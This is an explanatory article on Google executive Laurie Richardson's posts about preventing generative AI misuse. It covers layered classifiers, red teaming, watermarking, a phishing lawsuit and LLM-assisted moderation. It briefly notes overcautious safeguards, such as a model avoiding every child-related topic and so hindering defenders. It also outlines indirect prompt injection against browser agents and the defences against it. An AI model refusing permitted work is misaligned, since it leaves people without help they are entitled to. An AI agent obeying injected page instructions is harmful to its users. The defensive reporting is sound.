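# Laurie Richardson's Google blog posts on preventing misuse of generative AI

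## Who Laurie Richardson is and what she has published

Laurie Richardson is Google's Vice President for Trust and Safety, the organisation that writes and enforces the company's rules against abuse of its products. Between October 2023 and February 2026, she published seven texts under her name on how Google tries to prevent misuse of generative AI. They are blog posts, an edited speech and the forewords to two longer reports.

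Google's official profile, *Laurie Richardson*, describes her job as leading "the global team responsible for protecting our users and platforms from abuse", through both policies and technology. Online companies use the term "trust and safety" for the staff who decide what people may do on a service, look for those who break the rules, and act against them. According to TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams*, a guide from the field's professional association, the work differs considerably between companies, depending on the product, the kinds of abuse it attracts and its customers. Some teams must also defend users' freedom of expression, which can conflict with removing content.

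Kristie Canegallo, who ran Google's trust and safety organisation in 2019, wrote about that tension in *Meet the teams keeping our corner of the internet safer*. Canegallo said thousands of people worked on products from Gmail to Maps, and described the job as making rules "that we can enforce consistently on much-debated lines". Amanda Storey, a director in the organisation, told EnterpriseAM that Google spends about $1 billion a year on trust and safety. That sum covers the whole field, including scams and the protection of minors, not just generative AI.

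Generative AI models produce text, images, audio, video or code in response to an instruction, called a prompt. A large language model (LLM) is a generative model trained on very large amounts of text. LLMs power Google's chatbot Gemini, as they did its predecessor, Bard. A classifier sorts content into categories, such as "breaks this rule" and "does not". A company can run one on the prompt before the model answers, on the answer before the user sees it, or on material that users upload elsewhere. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail or break its rules so that its makers can fix the faults before someone with worse intentions finds them. Richardson's subject involves LLMs in two ways, since people can misuse them and Google's staff can use them to find abuse.

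### The signed texts

In order of publication, the texts known to carry Richardson's name are these:

- October 2023: Google's *Our responsible approach to building guardrails for generative AI*, a blog post on the protections around the company's generative products.
- May 2024: the foreword to Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), a report on how the company builds and checks AI from research to release.
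- October 2024: Google's *Our ongoing work to build and deploy responsible AI* (2024), an edited keynote from the company's Responsible AI Summit in Paris.
- 14 November 2024: the first scams advisory, in what became a recurring public bulletin on current online fraud.
- February 2025: the foreword to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), an annual account of how the company manages AI risks.
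- 6 November 2025: the third scams advisory.
- February 2026: the blog post by Richardson and King (2026), *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, which introduces that year's edition. Helen King was Vice President for Responsibility at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory.

### Whose words they are

Little in these texts is personal. In both forewords and the 2026 post, "we" means Google, and the opinions are the company's. Even the Paris keynote, which Richardson delivered, is published as an excerpt edited for brevity, according to the editor's note above it.

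The Paris keynote also repeated wording from an earlier Google speech. On 26 October 2023, almost a year before Paris, Storey gave a similar speech in Brussels, which Google published in edited form as Storey (2023), *Our ongoing work to fight misinformation online*. IT World Canada's *Google fights misinformation with LLMs* reported Storey's claim that Google could train a model to find one kind of abuse in "a matter of days, instead of weeks or months". Google's text of the Paris keynote contains the same phrase with different punctuation. Both executives most likely drew on approved company wording.

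A foreword ties its signer to a report even more loosely. Richardson presents and vouches for the two reports, but that does not make her their author. In the 2025 foreword, she calls the third of Google's AI Principles, the company's general commitments on developing the technology, "collaborative partnership", while the term in the body of the report is "collaborative progress". The difference may just be loose editing, but it is also what one would expect if different people drafted the foreword and the report.

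Richardson does not sign everything that her organisation publishes on the subject. Susan Jasper, Vice President of Trust and Safety Solutions, signed the December 2023 post on AI and the coming year's elections, as Futurum Group's *Google Announces Strategies to Combat Misuse of AI In 2024 Elections* noted. Karen Courington signed the second scams advisory, and Richardson is not known to have signed the June 2026 advisory. Richardson's seven texts therefore do not include Google's main statement on the 2024 elections.

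The texts are best read as Google's positions, which Richardson answers for as the executive in charge. They are good evidence of what the company was willing to commit to publicly on a given date, but not of Richardson's private views or of what people argued about before publication.

### The principles that recur

The oldest of the recurring phrases pairs boldness with responsibility. In October 2023, Google wrote in its guardrails post that "it's imperative to be bold and responsible together". Seven months later, in the foreword to Google's lifecycle report, Richardson wrote that the company's approach "must be both bold and responsible", which she explained as seeking to maximise benefits and minimise risks. The phrase is easy to agree with because it presents quick release and caution as compatible. The foreword has no example of the harder cases, in which a company has to give up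 some of one to get more of the other. The guardrails post comes closer to giving one. In its Korean edition, which has Richardson's name and title at the foot, Google explained that it had launched Bard and its generative search service as experiments because LLMs sometimes produce wrong results.

Another constant is that protection should be part of a product's design. The first main heading of the guardrails post is "Building protections into our products from the outset". The 2024 foreword uses the phrase "from start to finish", which extends the idea from the design stage to the whole life of a system. By 2026 Richardson and King presented the 2023 intention as achieved, describing an approach "now fully embedded within our product development and research lifecycles" that included monitoring and repair after launch. Their post is an introduction to a report, so evidence for this claim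 has to come from the report itself or from outsiders.

Richardson also writes repeatedly that no company can do this alone. According to the Korean edition of the 2023 post, AI creates complex problems that a company such as Google cannot solve by itself, so businesses, academics, civil society and governments must work together. The post names several bodies through which Google was already doing so, including the Frontier Model Forum, which it had started with other leading AI laboratories. In 2024 the wording was "a collective effort that benefits from transparency". In 2025 partnership was added to the list of principles, alongside bold innovation and responsible development, and in 2026 the wording was "deep partnership with governments, academics and civil society".

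This principle has practical value in preventing misuse, because a person refused by one company's chatbot can try another's, and an invisible mark in an AI-made image helps only where software checks for it. But it also makes it harder to say who is at fault when protection fails.

In February 2026, Richardson and King added wide access as a component of responsibility, writing that responsibility "is not only about stopping bad outputs" but also about "enabling broad access to these tools". Richardson had promised to maximise AI's benefits in 2024 and had written in 2025 of people, businesses and governments around the world sharing in them, but those texts treated benefits as something that responsible conduct should protect or make possible.

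If providing access is itself a responsible act, then a refusal, a filter or a delayed launch works against Google's responsibilities as well as its commercial interests. This view is defensible, because a filter that blocks a nurse's question about overdoses does some harm. But it leaves open how much misuse is acceptable for a given amount of access, and the post offers only the hope of "striking the right balance". Its examples are flood forecasts covering 700 million people, work on the human genome and the prevention of blindness. Google didn't have to weigh public access to a chatbot or an image generator against misuse in any of these cases, so they give little guidance on the trade-off that a trust and safety team faces.

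The 2026 post drops the word "bold" and the experimental framing of 2023. It describes AI as "a helpful, proactive partner" that people and businesses are fitting into their ordinary work. These changes are weak evidence that Richardson changed her mind, since King also signed the post, the products had changed a great deal since 2023, and the words are the company's.

### Where the team sits in Google

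Those two signatures reflect a division of labour that Google had set up two years earlier. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that Google was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It had recently moved other responsibility teams into the central Trust and Safety organisation, where it was putting more money into testing and evaluating AI. Pichai said the aim was clearer accountability and a better flow of information between the people who handle models, products and users. This gave Richardson's organisation a larger role in checking AI products, as well as policing how people use them.

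One of the moves Pichai had in mind was probably the break-up of the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), whose members, about 30 in all, reviewed AI projects against the company's AI Principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that, according to a Google spokesperson, 90 percent of the team moved to Trust and Safety and the rest stayed where they were. The spokesperson said the change showed Google's commitment to responsible AI but declined to explain how RESIN's reviews would continue, and some of the report's sources had not heard either. The report places Trust and Safety within global affairs, which also handles Google's lobbying and public policy.

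Global affairs was in the news again in August 2026, this time over King's side of the arrangement. Early that month, Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced new leadership for DeepMind under Koray Kavukcuoglu. About three weeks later Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal*, who had seen an internal email, reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility unit of roughly 90 people into global affairs. The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. In *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, Drecksler (2026) summarised Woo's report that staff had told managers the change would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down.

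DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) added the worry that the unit might become less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported much the same fears. These accounts overlap so heavily that they probably all draw on the *Journal*'s reporting, and their number adds little weight to the complaint.

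Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, for the Russian technology site iXBT, that King, who led the unit, said its line of work and headcount would not change, that it would keep its access to DeepMind and to computing infrastructure, and that Google would continue to support outside publication of its research.

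King's assurances directly answer the complaint about access, and the staff will be able to tell whether Google keeps them. They do less to answer the complaint about independence, which is about whom the unit reports to. A team that finds a dangerous capability in a new model may have to recommend a delay, and it would now do so from inside the division that represents the company to governments. The objectors in 2026 were making the same argument Pichai made in 2024, when he justified moving responsibility staff to DeepMind by the value of sitting near the people who build the models.

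The effect on Richardson is less clear. If Trust and Safety was still part of global affairs in August 2026, as it had been in early 2024, the move put King's unit and Richardson's in the same division. That would fit Google's explanation that it was bringing its responsibility teams together. Her position does not seem to have changed. Google's profile still listed her as Vice President for Trust and Safety in June 2026, and the August reports were about King's unit.

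## What the posts say about rules, testing and blocking

Google's guardrails post of October 2023 already describes, more briefly, most of the measures in its later reports. Some have little to do with misuse. Google wrote that it had developed tools and datasets for finding unfair bias in its models, and that it asked outsiders to help assess its training data. Biased output is a fault in the product, and it can hurt people whose requests were innocent. Google also offers a copyright indemnity, under which it takes responsibility if someone sues a customer of certain Workspace or Cloud services over training data or generated output.

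The post's other measures address misuse. Google's staff and outside experts carry out red teaming, looking for security holes and wider social risks, and in August 2023 the company took part in a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Google uses classifiers to enforce its prohibited use policy. It was gradually opening its generative search service to teenagers at the time, and it limited what they could see on topics such as bullying and age-restricted or illegal substances. It also said it was committed to finding ways to add a metadata label and an invisible SynthID watermark to every image its products generated. The post gives no figures on how well any of these measures worked.

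### One forbidden request, step by step

Suppose someone asks Gemini how to make an illegal drug. Google outlined in 2023 what should happen next and filled in details over the following two years:

1. A classifier checks the prompt. If it marks the prompt as a violation, the product gives no answer.
2. If the prompt gets through, the model writes a reply. Google explained in 2025 that it tunes its models towards safe answers and gives them standing instructions on how to behave, so the model may decline without any filter stepping in.
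3. A second check follows before the user sees the reply. Google confirmed in its 2024 paper that protections apply both to the prompt and to the output.
4. After a block, the product may point the user to help. Google mentioned this for sensitive topics such as self-harm and dangerous acts.

The second check exists because a harmless-looking prompt can produce a harmful reply, and because people disguise what they want. As a hypothetical example, if each check missed one forbidden request in ten and the misses were unrelated, the two together would miss one in a hundred. In practice the misses are probably related, because a request that looks innocent tends to get a reply that looks innocent too. In those cases the second check helps much less than it would if the misses were unrelated. Each extra check also adds another chance of refusing a legitimate question.

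Referrals to help can also fail. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, a response to a suit involving a Gemini user, describes safeguards meant to guide people to professional support when they express distress. It adds that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect".

### What the later reports added

The 2024 paper divides Google's work into four phases. In Research, staff study possible harms, and in Design they write rules and build safeguards. Govern covers risk assessment, red teaming and monitoring, and Share covers what the company publishes about its models. Google said it assesses the model and the finished product separately because the same model can carry different risks in different products. It had also built a new team to attack its products in search of harmful content, in addition to its existing red team for security and privacy.

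Google took the headings for its 2025 report from the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards body, which has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, a company sets rules and responsibilities, identifies the risks, tests for them and reduces them. The report gives more detail about launches than the previous one. According to Google, executives review test results before deciding on a release, and products go first to employees, then to trusted outside testers, then to a small share of users. Products for under-18s need extra testing. Google also distinguishes evaluations, which mainly measure known risks, from red teaming, which can find unknown ones.

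The 2025 report is vague about results. In a case study on Gemma, Google's family of openly released models, the company wrote that safety results were "within acceptable thresholds" for its internal policies. The case study does not include the thresholds or the scores.

Richardson alone signed the foreword to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Its wording is close to that of her blog post with King, but it keeps the "bold" and "responsible" pairing that the post dropped. The main new subject is agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as filling in forms or buying things on websites. Agents complicate the sequence above because the forbidden instruction doesn't have to come from the user. Someone can hide it in a web page that the agent reads, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

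Google described a separate model that reviews each action proposed by the agent in its Chrome browser and can veto any that don't fit the user's request. Another mechanism restricts the agent to data relevant to the task, and a classifier checks each page for injected instructions. The agent needs the user's confirmation to make payments, post on social media or use passwords. To test these defences, security researchers write a starting set of attacks and LLMs generate variations on them. Google also built a closed imitation of the web to try attacks without exposing the real one.

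After launch, Google draws on user feedback, usage logs and reports from social media and trusted partners. It also gives outsiders access before release, including the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research. This describes Google's procedures much more fully than the 2023 post did, but not all of them were in place, as Google was "currently implementing" the automated monitors that would watch an agent during tests.

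### Counting red-team exercises

Google said in the 2026 report that its Content Adversarial Red Team (CART) completed over 350 exercises "in 2025 alone", which is the report's most concrete testing figure. In the 2025 report, Google put the number at "over 150" but gave no period, so it may be a total since the team began. If CART is the new team in the 2024 paper, as seems likely, those 150 exercises could cover less than a year, so the two figures don't show that testing more than doubled from one year to the next.

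The number of exercises is reasonable evidence that Google has a standing team and uses it often. It is weak evidence about safety, since an exercise might mean spending an afternoon on one feature or weeks on a new model. Google did not report how many attacks succeeded, how serious the failures were or how many it fixed before launch. The number could also be larger because Google has more products to test. A more useful figure would be the share of attacks that made a product produce forbidden content, measured with the same attacks before and after the repairs.

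### Watermarks and records of origin

SynthID and C2PA can help people find out where an image came from, but unlike the classifiers, they don't stop anyone from making it. SynthID puts a mark in the content that people cannot perceive but special software can detect. The standard from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a record of how the file was made and edited. Google joined the coalition's steering committee in 2024.

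Google has expanded its use of SynthID watermarks since the 2023 post, which concerned images. By May 2024 it had extended SynthID to text and video from Gemini, and it called such methods "still nascent and case-specific". In 2025 Google wrote that the outputs of its generative products "typically" carried the watermark, which leaves room for exceptions. It also required new applications that generate audio or video to include SynthID or something equally robust. Later that year it announced SynthID Detector, a portal for checking content, and added a similar check to the Gemini app. C2PA records now accompany photographs from the Pixel 10 phone's camera app and images from Google's Nano Banana Pro model.

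A negative result from the detector is much less informative than a positive one, because the image might be a photograph or might come from another company's model. Google seems to accept this, since its 2026 report also describes Backstory, an experimental tool for judging images that have no watermark.

### The rules and their enforcement

The current rules, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), date from 17 December 2024 and fall into four groups:

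- Dangerous or illegal activity, including child sexual abuse material, help for violent extremism, intimate imagery without consent, instructions for making illegal substances, and tracking people without their consent.
- Attacks on security, including spam, phishing, malware and attempts to get round the safety filters.
- Sexually explicit, violent or hateful content, and harassment.
- Deception, including scams, impersonation, false claims of expertise and passing off generated content as purely human work.

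The March 2023 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* was in force when Richardson's 2023 post appeared. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite added no new rules and did not change enforcement. The rewrite made some bans explicit, such as those on phishing and on intimate imagery without consent. Google may also now allow otherwise forbidden uses for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

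Those exceptions require judgement, and so do many of the bans. Four of the five entries under deception apply only if the person acts "in order to deceive". A classifier can't determine from a request for a speech in a politician's style whether the user wants it for a comedy sketch or a fraud.

Google says in a help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, that it finds suspected violations through automated systems and human review. It notifies users of confirmed violations in the product or by email. If someone repeatedly violates the policy, Google may restrict their use of its generative products or their whole Google account, and they can appeal.

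Anyone can look up Google's rules, the penalties for breaking them, the teams that test its products and the points at which it checks a request. The 2023 post and the three reports do not include the share of forbidden requests that Google's systems block, the share of legitimate requests they refuse, or the number of accounts Google has restricted.

There are decent reasons to withhold some of this information. Nobody can count misses directly, because a miss is a request the system did not notice, and detailed results could show attackers which weaknesses to exploit. But Google could estimate the number of misses by having people review a random sample of conversations, and publishing an annual average would help attackers very little. Without such figures, readers can't tell a strict system from a lax one with the same written procedures.

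### What a study of real cases found

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Jigsaw (a Google unit that studies online threats) and Google.org (the company's charitable arm) have collected cases of past misuse. For *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) gathered media reports from January 2023 to March 2024, using a manual search and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 191 cases, involving many companies' tools. Two of the researchers independently identified the tactics in each report and then settled their disagreements.

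Nearly nine in ten of the examples involved people using the systems' ordinary abilities, such as imitating a voice or producing text in bulk. The rest were attacks on the systems themselves, and almost all of those were research demonstrations, with Marchal and colleagues finding only two real-world instances. Impersonation was the most common tactic.

Influencing public opinion was the most common goal, at 27 percent, followed by making money from products and services (21 percent), scams and fraud (18 percent) and harassment (6 percent). These percentages are based on 249 recorded uses of tactics, according to the paper's tables, although the paper presents them as shares of cases. One case could involve several tactics, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how common each goal was.

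The most important finding for Google's rules is that new, lower-level misuse often broke no product's terms of service. Marchal and colleagues gave examples such as campaigns that used a candidate's synthetic voice to address voters in their own languages without disclosing that it was synthetic, and activists who recreated the voices of dead shooting victims to argue for gun control. They did not count such cases, so the study does not support a percentage. Better classifiers would not help much with this kind of use, because there is no violation to detect, but disclosure rules might help. In their summary of the study, *Mapping the misuse of generative AI*, Marchal and Xu (2024) pointed to Google's requirements that YouTube creators and election advertisers disclose realistic synthetic material.

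The study is now a historical record of the first wave of public tools, and it doesn't measure how often they were misused. Marchal and Xu acknowledged that journalists prefer striking cases, and covert misuse may never reach the press. The study also doesn't compare these tools with older methods such as ordinary photo editing, which anecdotal evidence at the time suggested were still more common.

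Later evidence fills only part of the gap. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, a study mostly by Google staff, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held six-hour workshops with 43 experts on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and extremism. The participants thought that generative AI had made attacks faster, larger and easier to start. They expected attackers to outpace existing defences at first and defenders to gain stronger tools later. These are informed opinions, without figures for how often attacks occur. *Google Joins the Fight Against Fraud*, by the law firm Baird Holm, reports that the FBI has counted more than 22,000 complaints with some connection to AI and losses above $893 million. Those totals depend on victims noticing and reporting the use of AI, and they do not show which company's products the criminals used.

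### The Outsider Enterprise lawsuit

On 12 June 2026 Google sued the "Outsider Enterprise", a China-based operation it accuses of selling software for phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords and card details. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026), Google called the suit its first legal action over the alleged use of Gemini for scams against US consumers. Google alleges in its complaint that the operation encouraged customers to have Gemini and other AI tools write code for their sites, and includes screenshots from tutorial videos showing this.

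The policy already banned phishing. But the requests in the tutorials were for "gift redemption" pages, which an honest shop might also ask for. The offence was mostly in what people did with the code afterwards, which neither the prompt check nor the output check would easily reveal. It is unclear from press accounts of the complaint whether Gemini refused any of these requests, or how many it answered. Much of the evidence in those accounts came from outside the chatbot: web addresses Google had detected, messages Android users had reported, and the group's own Telegram channels.

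Estimates of the losses differ enormously. In its public statement, *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more*, Google wrote of hundreds of thousands of victims and losses "estimated in the millions". The complaint has no loss estimate, as Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) noted. The FBI's figure is $1.9 billion, which CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses* reported for an operation that had run since July 2023 and reached 55 countries.

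Money (2026) attributed the $1.9 billion to websites built with Gemini, but the evidence does not fully support this. In July 2023 Google's chatbot was still called Bard, and the software also came with more than 290 ready-made templates. Nobody has published an estimate of how much Gemini contributed to the losses.

Google's response relied mainly on measures outside the model. It worked with three US phone carriers to block the texts and with the FBI, which seized domains and some of the group's money. It also blocked Google Drive accounts that the group had used to store stolen data, showed browser warnings on the phishing sites and backed seven anti-scam bills in Congress. 9to5Google's *Google sues cybercrime network that used Gemini for financial scams* pointed out that Google's public statement does not explicitly mention the use of Gemini, although the complaint does. The statement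 also does not announce any change to Gemini's safeguards.

Later in June, a federal judge in New York barred the operation's members from using Gemini and other AI tools for the scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. Google's policy already forbade this use, and the company had told the court that it did not know the defendants' real names.

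## Using AI to find abuse on Google's products

In the Paris keynote of October 2024, Richardson described LLMs as a tool for Google's own enforcement staff. The staff look for abuse in what people post, sell or advertise on Google's products, whether or not they made it with AI. Checking prompts and replies in Gemini is a separate job, although both use classifiers.

### From an analyst's insight to a classifier

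The method in the keynote has four steps:

1. An analyst notices a new kind of abuse.
2. An LLM writes thousands of variations of it.
3. Google trains a classifier on those variations.
4. Whatever the classifier flags goes automatically to the enforcement teams.

For the first step, YouTube has an Intelligence Desk that watches the news, social media and user reports for new trends, according to Google's entry on disinfocode.eu, the website of the EU's code on disinformation. The second step addresses the shortage of labelled examples of new kinds of abuse, since a classifier normally learns from many.

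Richardson said the aim was to build a model for a specific kind of abuse in days instead of weeks or months. She said this would help, for example, against new Russian disinformation narratives after the invasion of Ukraine and against counterfeit goods, which are hard to tell from real ones and appear in huge numbers. She did not say that Google had a working classifier for either.

The only result Richardson reported was that Google had doubled the number of languages covered by its on-device safety classifiers in a single quarter. These classifiers run on the user's phone or computer instead of Google's servers. She did not say how many languages they covered before, so it is unclear how many were added.

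Richardson described the systems as prototypes with "impressive results so far" and said Google was still testing them for accuracy. Google had been saying much the same for a year. Storey had already spoken of days instead of weeks in October 2023, and two months later Jasper wrote in a post on the elections, quoted by Futurum Group, that Google was "experimenting with building faster and more adaptable enforcement systems".

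### What generated examples can miss

Google's paper *ShieldGemma* (2024) contains the closest public example of the second and third steps. It describes classifiers for chatbot prompts and replies, not the prototypes in the keynote, but it explains how to train a classifier mainly on LLM-written text.

Google's researchers had Gemini list harmful topics and types of writing, such as emails and tweets, and then write requests that combined them. This produced 100,000 examples, counting both requests and replies. One LLM then criticised batches of these, and another used the criticism to write 20,000 more that were harder or more varied. The researchers added 14,000 examples from an existing dataset and used an algorithm to pick 15,000 from the combined set, favouring those that an earlier model had difficulty classifying. Three people rated each one, and the majority rating became its label.

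Google needed the raters because an LLM doesn't always produce what it is asked for. When instructed to produce hate speech involving stereotypes about chefs, the LLM wrote a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are, which is rude but hardly hate speech. Richardson did not mention a human check between the second and third steps. If the prototypes need one, the process saves less time.

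The mid-sized ShieldGemma classifier beat Meta's LlamaGuard by an average of 10.8 points on two outside benchmarks, and *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) extended the method to images. But real abusers choose their words to get past filters, and an LLM asked to vary an analyst's idea may stay too close to it.

Some evidence supports this worry. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, trained models to rewrite toxic text in neutral language. Models trained on LLM-written insults did up to 30 percent worse than those trained on human-written ones, because the LLMs reused the same few insults. Detection is a different task, but a classifier trained on the same narrow vocabulary would probably perform poorly too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which chatbots tended to avoid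 writing certain kinds of abuse. Google could presumably lift such limits for its own staff.

Moderation models that do well on generated text can still fail on real posts. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), LLM moderators did well on synthetic benchmarks but badly on real tweets, and LlamaGuard failed to flag a tweet urging Australia to send African immigrants back. *PersonaHate* (2026) is more encouraging, since detectors trained on its synthetic hate speech also worked on other datasets. Even so, the researchers used outside benchmarks for evaluation and warned that synthetic data alone may not fully capture real hate speech. It seems right to use generated examples to get started quickly and real posts for testing. Richardson did not say whether Google was testing its prototypes on generated or real posts.

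### Why the error rate matters

The keynote includes no error rates, but even a low error rate can produce many false flags. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 items were abusive, a hypothetical Google classifier that caught 95 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would flag 950 abusive items and 9,990 that were not abusive.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
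| Abusive | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 9 percent of the flags are correct, because there are far more harmless items to flag by mistake than abusive items to catch. If half of the million items were abusive, 99 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

The rarity in the example is realistic. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) estimates that 0.10 to 0.12 percent of YouTube views in the first quarter of 2025 were of videos that broke the company's rules. The share among uploads may be quite different, because many bad videos had already been removed before these views took place.

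If Google removed everything the hypothetical classifier flagged, it would take down more than ten harmless items for each abusive one. Having people review the flagged items first avoids this, but they have to look at eleven or twelve items to find one violation, and they never see the 50 violations the classifier missed. Catching those 50 would barely change the share of flags that are correct, but cutting the share of harmless items that get flagged from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise the share of correct flags to about half.

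In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content using Large Language Models* (2024), Thomas, Kelley and other Google staff gave an LLM the written policy and a few examples, without training it for the task, and asked whether comments broke the rules. On test sets in which half the comments did, the LLM's agreement with human raters ranged from 90 percent for harassment to about 98 percent for election misinformation.

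Thomas and colleagues then tested an LLM on a live queue of user reports, about 90 percent of which were wrong. For 30 days it classified a sample of 2,700 items alongside the human reviewers, without affecting any decisions. It was useful mainly for filtering out mistaken reports. The researchers estimated that it could have spared reviewers 41.5 percent of the queue, but would have discarded 4.9 percent of the real violations.

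In a second trial, the LLM highlighted suspicious words for the reviewers. They caught 9 percentage points more of the violations and were right more often when they called something a violation, but they did not work faster. Human verdicts are fallible too, and when the LLM and the raters disagreed about hate speech, the researchers sided with the LLM slightly more often. They also warned that an LLM may lack information about events after its training, which is a problem for detecting the emerging abuse that Richardson had in mind.

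### Results since the keynote

Google's advertising business has published the most on this. The best evidence on speed is an abstract by Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means looking up relevant material and adding it to an LLM's prompt, here to help it classify ads. The researchers reported acting on new kinds of violation in "O(1) days", mathematical shorthand that here probably means "a few days". This is the speed Richardson hoped for, and the method doesn't obviously need thousands of invented variations. The abstract gives no error rates.

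LLMs are too expensive to run on every ad, so before the keynote Google had developed a system that uses them on only a small share. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system started with 400 million image ads from 30 days. It picked out suspicious ones, dropped duplicates and sampled the remainder, which left about 400,000 for the LLM to review. It then copied each verdict to near-identical images. For a policy on sexual content, the system labelled roughly twice as many images as an older model did, with fewer wrong labels.

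The annual totals are much larger. The 2024 totals come from Search Engine Land, and the 2025 totals come from Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, published in April 2026.

| Google Ads enforcement | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Scam-related ads among them | 415 million | 602 million |
| Ads restricted | 9.1 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Advertiser accounts suspended | 39.2 million | 24.9 million |

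Google credits LLMs with much of this work, but the totals can't show how much the LLMs contributed. The number of blocked ads rises when detection improves, but it also rises when more people submit bad ads or when Google changes its rules, as it did 35 times in 2025.

Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, the post that accompanied the 2025 report, says the company's systems caught "over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ever served". According to the report, this is a share of the 8.3 billion ads Google blocked or removed, so it excludes bad ads that Google never found. One percent of 8.3 billion is 83 million, so tens of millions of ads may have run before Google removed them.

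Google also said that it had cut wrong suspensions of advertisers by 80 percent in 2025. This is evidence about accuracy, but without a baseline it could mean a fall from 10 percent of suspensions to 2 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. If Google was counting cases rather than measuring a rate, some of the fall would be due to its suspending 36 percent fewer accounts. PPC Land reported that Google attributed the drop in suspensions to greater precision. Suspensions had tripled in 2024, from 12.7 million in 2023.

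User reports are better evidence than figures on Google's own activity, because they come from people who saw the ads. Rodriguez (2025) wrote in *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI* that reports of ads impersonating public figures fell by 90 percent in 2024. Google had also put over 100 experts on the problem, changed its policy and suspended more than 700,000 accounts, so the drop can't be attributed to LLMs alone. Campaign Asia's *Google uses AI to block harmful ads* still described gaps and inconsistencies between markets.

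The keynote's two examples, counterfeit goods and Russian disinformation, are hard to trace in these reports. Counterfeit goods are the smallest category of blocked ads in 2025, at about 513,000, which could mean that few people tried to advertise them or that Google caught few of the ads. Russian disinformation has no category of its own.

Google publishes actual error rates in its EU transparency report because European law requires platforms to do so, as the European Commission explains. Google reported that human reviewers overturned 0.17 percent of its fully automated decisions on ads from EU advertisers in the first half of 2025. This figure appears to count every unreviewed decision as correct. On Google Shopping, people appealed against fewer than 0.07 percent of automated actions, but Google reversed its decision in 71 percent of the appeals it had finished considering. People with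 a good case are more likely to appeal, so 71 percent is surely too high as an overall error rate, while the share of all actions overturned, below 0.05 percent, is probably too low.

The figures for Google Maps are sounder, because people checked a random sample of contributions. The automated decisions were right 88 percent of the time. Accuracy was 94 percent in Greek and Norwegian, but only 76 percent in Irish and 72 percent in Maltese. Google does not say which of these systems use LLMs.

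The evidence since 2024 therefore supports Richardson's hopes for speed and scale, at least in advertising. There is much less evidence on accuracy, and Google has not published error rates for the prototypes she described.

### What 43 experts expected

The workshops that Kelley and colleagues reported on in April 2026 covered more kinds of abuse than the ads reports. Most of the researchers work at Google, including Kelley and Thomas, who also worked on the 2024 experiment with human raters. They ran the workshops at Google offices between March 2024 and January 2025 and paid the participants, who knew of Google's role. Such discussions can reveal problems that a benchmark leaves out, but they can't measure a detection system's accuracy.

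The experts described how a romance scammer who once had to write to victims by hand could now supervise many chatbots from a dashboard. Propagandists can use AI to work in languages they don't speak. Platforms have long relied on digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, which don't match newly generated ones.

The participants hoped that AI would help defenders by sorting the easy cases, covering languages with few moderators, and sparing people from looking at the worst material. They also saw uses in investigations, such as tracing the accounts and payments behind a scam. Some of this optimism came from an exercise in which the researchers asked participants to write a hopeful story set two years ahead. In one story, trust and safety teams use AI to generate training data, solve online toxicity and live "happily ever after".

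Election experts were not generally optimistic about fully automating decisions on misinformation, because the judgements are too subtle. The researchers warned that overly strict safeguards on AI models can hinder defenders, for instance when a model avoids every topic related to children. One moderator liked having easy cases to decide and said that a team also learns its own rules from them. An expert on harassment feared that executives would see software handling the obvious hate speech cheaply, fail to understand the coded material left to people, and fire the moderators.

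## The scam advisories and the press coverage of the posts

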